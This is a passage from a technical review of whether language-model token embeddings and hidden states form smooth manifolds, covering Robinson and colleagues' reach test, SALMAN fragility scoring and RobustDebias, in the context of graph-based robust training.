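Some smooth curve passes through any finite set of points, so a vocabulary trivially lies on a manifold unless we limit how sharply the manifold can bend. Robinson and colleagues limit it through the reach, which is the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the manifold has a single closest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has a reach of 1. Tighter bends lower the reach, as do folds that nearly touch.

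They test the area around each token against three null hypotheses:

- The vectors lie on a manifold without an edge, with at least the assumed reach.
- At small radii, the vectors fit a "fibre bundle" with the same reach.
- At larger radii, the vectors fit such a bundle.

The fibre bundle hypothesis is weaker than the manifold hypothesis because it allows noise around a surface. An example is a long strip of width 1, where position along the strip is the signal and position across it is the noise. A disc of radius 0.25 in the middle of the strip lies inside it, and doubling the radius makes the area four times as large. A disc of radius 5 sticks out on both sides, so doubling its radius only about doubles the area it shares with the strip. The strip therefore looks two-dimensional close up and one-dimensional further away. In a fibre bundle the noise can have any number of dimensions, but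 it must have the same number everywhere.

### Counting the neighbours of one token

The test for a single token has four steps.

1. Measure the distance from the token's vector to every other token's vector.
2. For each radius $r$, count the tokens within that distance. Call the count $N(r)$.
3. Plot $\log N(r)$ against $\log r$. For tokens spread evenly over a flat $d$-dimensional surface, the plot is a straight line of slope $d$.
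4. Look for radii where the slope changes, and test each change at a significance level of 0.001. Any significant change counts against the manifold. A significant *increase* also counts against the fibre bundle, because noise around a surface can only make the slope fall as the radius grows.

Robinson and colleagues illustrate this with the dollar sign in GPT-2. Its slope changes at a radius of about 3.8, which counts against the manifold hypothesis, and rises at about 4.0, which counts against the fibre-bundle hypothesis at larger radii. The cent sign's slope changes once, at about 3.9, which counts only against the manifold hypothesis. The hash sign's slope does not change and gives a dimension of about 53. They chose these tokens for illustration, and none of the changes is significant at the 0.001 level.

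A slope of 53 also means that near and remote neighbours are at almost the same distance. The thousandth-nearest token to the hash sign is only about 9 per cent further away than the tenth-nearest. A k-NN graph would still pick out the closest tokens, but small changes in the vectors could change its edges considerably.

A change in token density can change the slope, whatever the shape of the surface. Suppose tokens lie along a straight line, with one token per unit of length up to a distance of 1 from the chosen token and ten per unit beyond that. The slope then jumps from 1 to 10 at a radius of 1, and the test would reject both the manifold and the fibre bundle if there were enough data. A rapid but smooth change in density would look almost the same. The theorem behind the test avoids this problem only in the limit of very small radii, where a vocabulary of fixed size has no data. Some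 rejections may therefore come from tokens in a sparse area beside a dense cluster.

### Which tokens failed

The table gives the number of tokens for which the test rejected each hypothesis. Llemma-7B is a model for mathematics, and the other three are general language models. The chance column gives 0.1 per cent of the vocabulary, the average number of rejections an uncorrected test would produce if the manifold hypothesis were true for every token.

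| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Expected by chance | Bundle rejected, small radius | Bundle rejected, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Robinson and colleagues say that their p-values account for multiple testing. If so, chance would produce hardly any rejections, and the close match between the third and fourth columns would be a strange coincidence. The match suggests, but doesn't prove, that the listed p-values are uncorrected.

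Even then, the conclusion could still hold. A Bonferroni correction at the 5 per cent level divides the threshold by the number of tokens tested. Applied to the listed p-values, it would leave seven of the 195 manifold rejections: three in Llemma-7B, two in GPT-2 and one in each of the other models. Every model would still have at least one irregular token, provided that the p-values are accurate at such extremes. But the test would no longer reject the hypothesis "frequently".

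The paper describes the irregular tokens in GPT-2 as ones that can only start a word, but its own list marks 45 of the 68 that way. It is hard to know whether this share is unusual without the same figure for the whole vocabulary. According to the paper, most of the irregular tokens in Pythia-6.9B are word fragments or short strings with little meaning of their own.

Robinson and colleagues also suggest that words with several meanings cause irregularities. The tokens that fail the fibre bundle test include "affect" and "monitor", each of which can be a noun or a verb, and "aunder", which becomes "launder" with one more letter. But many common English words have several meanings, so a few examples among 23 rejections are weak evidence. They also say that fibre bundle rejections are more common at larger radii, which they take as support for this idea, but their table has 13 at small radii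 and 10 at larger ones.

### What follows from the rejections

The dimension estimates are better evidence against a single manifold. A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but in GPT-2 the middle half of the small-radius estimates runs from 20 to 531. Estimates for individual points are noisy, but this range is very wide. On their poster, Robinson and colleagues link peaks in the distribution of these estimates to different kinds of token, such as numbers and months, whole English words, and word fragments. A collection of surfaces with different dimensions would fit this pattern.

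The median dimension also depends on scale, falling from 389 at small radii to 14 at larger ones in GPT-2, and from 48 to 6 in Mistral-7B. A low-dimensional surface with high-dimensional noise around it should show this kind of drop, so the medians fit the fibre bundle picture reasonably well even though some individual tokens do not. In Llemma-7B, at least half the small-radius estimates equal 4,096, the number of coordinates in each vector. If 32,016 points really had that many dimensions, the furthest would be only about 0.25 per cent further away than the nearest. The estimate probably means that distances at this scale carry almost no information about shape.

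Robinson and colleagues set the assumed reach by inspecting the plots for a random sample of tokens. They acknowledge that if the true reach is smaller, a rejected token may lie on a smooth but sharply curved surface. A failure to reject also doesn't show that the surface is smooth, so the test doesn't establish that the other 99.9 per cent of tokens are safe for methods that rely on a manifold.

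We can infer little from the result about the graphs that a robust training method would use. GDRO's nodes are training examples, which would be whole texts in a language task. Its graph would therefore connect text embeddings or a model's hidden states, the vectors that later layers compute from all the tokens read so far. A graph over single tokens would matter mainly for other purposes, such as protecting a model against swapped words.

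Robinson and colleagues do give an argument for why irregularities could carry over. They prove that a "generic" transformer, the type of network behind these models, preserves the structure of its input sequences in its output if one collects more than

$$m = \frac{2wd}{\ell}$$

output tokens and the context length $w$ is at least as large as the number collected. Here $d$ is the dimension of a surface that contains all the token vectors, and $\ell$ is their length. For Mistral-7B, with $d = 48$, the theorem requires 97 output tokens. For GPT-2, with $d = 389$, it requires 1,038, which is more than the context length of 1,024. They use the median dimension for $d$, although a surface containing every token must have at least the highest local dimension. Mistral-7B would still satisfy the condition at its upper quartile of 220.

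The theorem does not apply to a single vector that summarises a text, because averaging discards structure that a long output keeps. The theorem is also about generic models, so a trained model could be an exception. Robinson and colleagues did not measure whether prompts with irregular tokens give less stable responses, and they leave that to future experiments.

### Hidden states are a different case

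A limited search found no published rebuttal or replication of the token study. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) accepts that a single global manifold is unrealistic and assumes instead that a smooth manifold approximates the data in every sufficiently small neighbourhood. The token test also examines neighbourhoods, so this local assumption helps only if the relevant neighbourhoods are smaller than the radii at which the slopes change.

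The evidence on hidden states is more favourable. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates an intrinsic dimension of about 15 to 22 for the hidden states of GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models, whose vectors have between 768 and 2,048 entries. It also finds uniformly low curvature. The results were consistent across model sizes and families, but all the models were small by current standards, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

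These measurements do not contradict the token study, because they concern different vectors. They are also a weaker test, because an estimator returns a dimension for any data, and a low average can hide places where the points do not form a surface. Running Robinson and colleagues' test on hidden states would give a more direct comparison. The test works on any set of points and took about 12 hours per model on an ordinary desktop processor.

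Even if the estimates are right, nearest neighbours in hidden-state space may not be very close. If a million states were spread evenly over a 15-dimensional region, the tenth-nearest neighbour would be about 31 per cent as far away as a typical point, or 39 per cent in 22 dimensions. Real hidden states form clusters, which brings neighbours closer. But *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* finds that the clusters become more distinct in later layers, so a graph built there is more likely to split into disconnected pieces, and GDRO cannot move weight between them.

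*A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) studies the hidden states of sentences, which are closer to the units a text graph would use. It analyses about 9,800 chains of reasoning from eight models, containing about 40,000 steps from one sentence to the next. It models these steps in 40 dimensions, which it calls a practical approximation, and does not claim that the states lie on a 40-dimensional surface.

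*Mitigating Manifold Departure* (2026), which presents a method for models that process images as well as text, also assumes a manifold. It defines this as a low-dimensional surface such that most hidden states from normal use lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it. Nobody can compute that distance directly, so the method scores each new state by comparing it with a bank of stored ones. It sets the threshold so that only a chosen small share of the stored states would count as off the manifold. The low rate of alarms in normal use therefore results from the choice of threshold and does not support the assumption. In robust training, a score of this kind could still help detect new texts that lie outside the range a reweighted training set can represent.

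None of these works tests embeddings that condense a whole document into one vector. Their results for tokens and hidden states don't show whether an encoder trained to place similar documents together would produce a smoother space than a token table or would separate the documents into clusters.

### Ranking fragile texts with two graphs

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduce *SALMAN*, a method for finding the inputs on which a language model is most fragile. They argue that token vectors may not form a well-behaved manifold, so they condense each text into a single vector before looking for neighbours. The method compares two graphs of the same texts, one built from the model's first layer and one from its last.

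1. Run each text through the model. At the first and last layers, combine the outputs of the attention mechanism into one vector per text, with more weight on some tokens than on others.
2. Build a k-NN graph from each set of vectors. Treat every edge as an electrical resistor whose resistance is the squared distance between its ends.
3. Remove edges that other paths make redundant.
4. For each pair of neighbouring texts $p$ and $q$, compute the distortion $\gamma(p,q) = d_Y(p,q)/d_X(p,q)$, where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are the effective resistances between the texts in the first-layer and last-layer graphs.
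5. Score each text by averaging $\gamma^3 + \gamma^{-3}$ over its neighbours. A high score means that the text is fragile.

Effective resistance takes every path between two texts into account. If a direct edge has a resistance of 1 and a detour has a resistance of 2, current flows along both, and the effective resistance is 0.67. If GDRO uses the same edges and starts from equal weights, the energy its transport distance assigns to moving a small amount of weight between two points is proportional to the effective resistance between them. Step 3 keeps any edge that is the only link between two parts of the graph, because no other path makes it redundant. A pruning rule like this could make a graph for GDRO sparser without cutting off a minority.

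The score penalises stretching and squeezing equally. A pair with $\gamma = 1$ contributes 2, while a pair with $\gamma = 2$ or $\gamma = 0.5$ contributes 8.1. Squeezing matters because if a model maps very different texts to nearly the same vector, its answer may not change when it should. Because of the third power, one badly distorted pair can dominate a text's average.

The ranking depends on the relative scale of the two layers, unless the user normalises the vectors. Doubling every last-layer vector multiplies all last-layer resistances by four. Pairs with distortions of 0.5 and 2, which had contributed equally, would then have distortions of 2 and 8 and contributions of 8.1 and 512. The model may be just as stable as before, since its next layer could divide by two.

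Cheng and colleagues tested SALMAN on models from BERT to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. They report that attacks were more efficient and succeeded more often when they targeted the highest-scoring texts first, which is evidence that the score detects real fragility. They also gave these texts more weight during fine-tuning. According to the paper, this preserved or improved performance on new data and kept the model's internal representations closer to the original ones.

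SALMAN uses neighbour graphs on language-model embeddings but has no ambiguity set. Its scores fix the extra weights, which are not updated toward a worst case as the model's losses change during training. A text can get a high score even if the model handles it correctly, and a high loss alone does not give a mislabelled text extra weight. This probably makes SALMAN less sensitive to bad labels than KL-DRO, but it also means that a neglected group gets no extra weight unless its texts happen to be distorted.

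The method also does not show that its vectors lie on a manifold. Cheng and colleagues say that condensing each text makes manifold analysis tractable because the resulting vectors lie in a continuous space. But token vectors also lie in a continuous space, and Robinson and colleagues found irregularities among them.

### Reweighting sentences without a graph

Other work on language models applies DRO by reweighting examples or groups, without using distances between them. *Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) develops RobustDebias, a method that aims to reduce social bias in BERT models during fine-tuning. The training task is to fill in missing words. In a sentence such as "The doctor presented [blank] research at the conference", a biased model assigns a much higher probability to "his" than to "her".

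RobustDebias builds on top-$k$ DRO, which minimises the average of the $k$ largest losses in a batch. For a batch of $b$ examples, this is the same as the worst case over all weightings that give no example more than $1/k$:

$$\max_{p_i \le 1/k,\ \sum_i p_i = 1}\ \sum_{i=1}^b p_i \ell_i .$$

It is also a special case of an f-divergence ball, where $f$ is zero if an example gets at most $b/k$ times its ordinary weight and infinite if it gets more. In a batch of 64 with $k = 8$, each of the eight worst examples gets eight times its ordinary weight. Like other f-divergence balls, the method is vulnerable to bad labels. In the six-point example with $k = 2$, it would put half the weight on the mislabelled point.

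One of the methods that RobustDebias extends sorts sentences into hidden groups. A small network called an autoencoder compresses the vectors from the language model's encoder and assigns each sentence to a group. The method then minimises the average of the $k$ largest losses in the group where that average is highest. Gandhi and colleagues tested this earlier method with six groups. RobustDebias also trains the autoencoder with information about the type of bias a sentence involves, such as gender or religion, so the user does not need to write a list of biased words for each type.

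They report that RobustDebias reduced bias more than ordinary fine-tuning, earlier DRO methods and existing debiasing methods, for every type of bias they tested, with little effect on performance. However, the loss they print for the group DRO baseline weights each group's loss by the group's share of the batch, which gives the ordinary average loss. If their code follows this formula, the baseline is ERM rather than group DRO.

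It is also unclear why this objective should reduce bias. A group of sentences that mention gender contains both stereotyped and counter-stereotyped examples, and a model can lower its average loss on the group by learning the stereotype more accurately. The top-$k$ rule could help by concentrating on sentences to which the model assigns low probability, such as those in which the doctor is a woman, but it would also concentrate on sentences with typing errors or unusual names.

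This line of work is the closest to neighbour-based DRO on language models because it derives its hidden groups from embeddings. However, the groups have sharp boundaries, so two almost identical sentences on either side of a boundary can get very different weights, while GDRO would let weight flow between them. A limited search found no method that builds a k-NN ambiguity set on language-model embeddings, so there is no direct evidence yet on whether the irregularities in token space, or the smoother estimates for hidden states, affect this kind of training.
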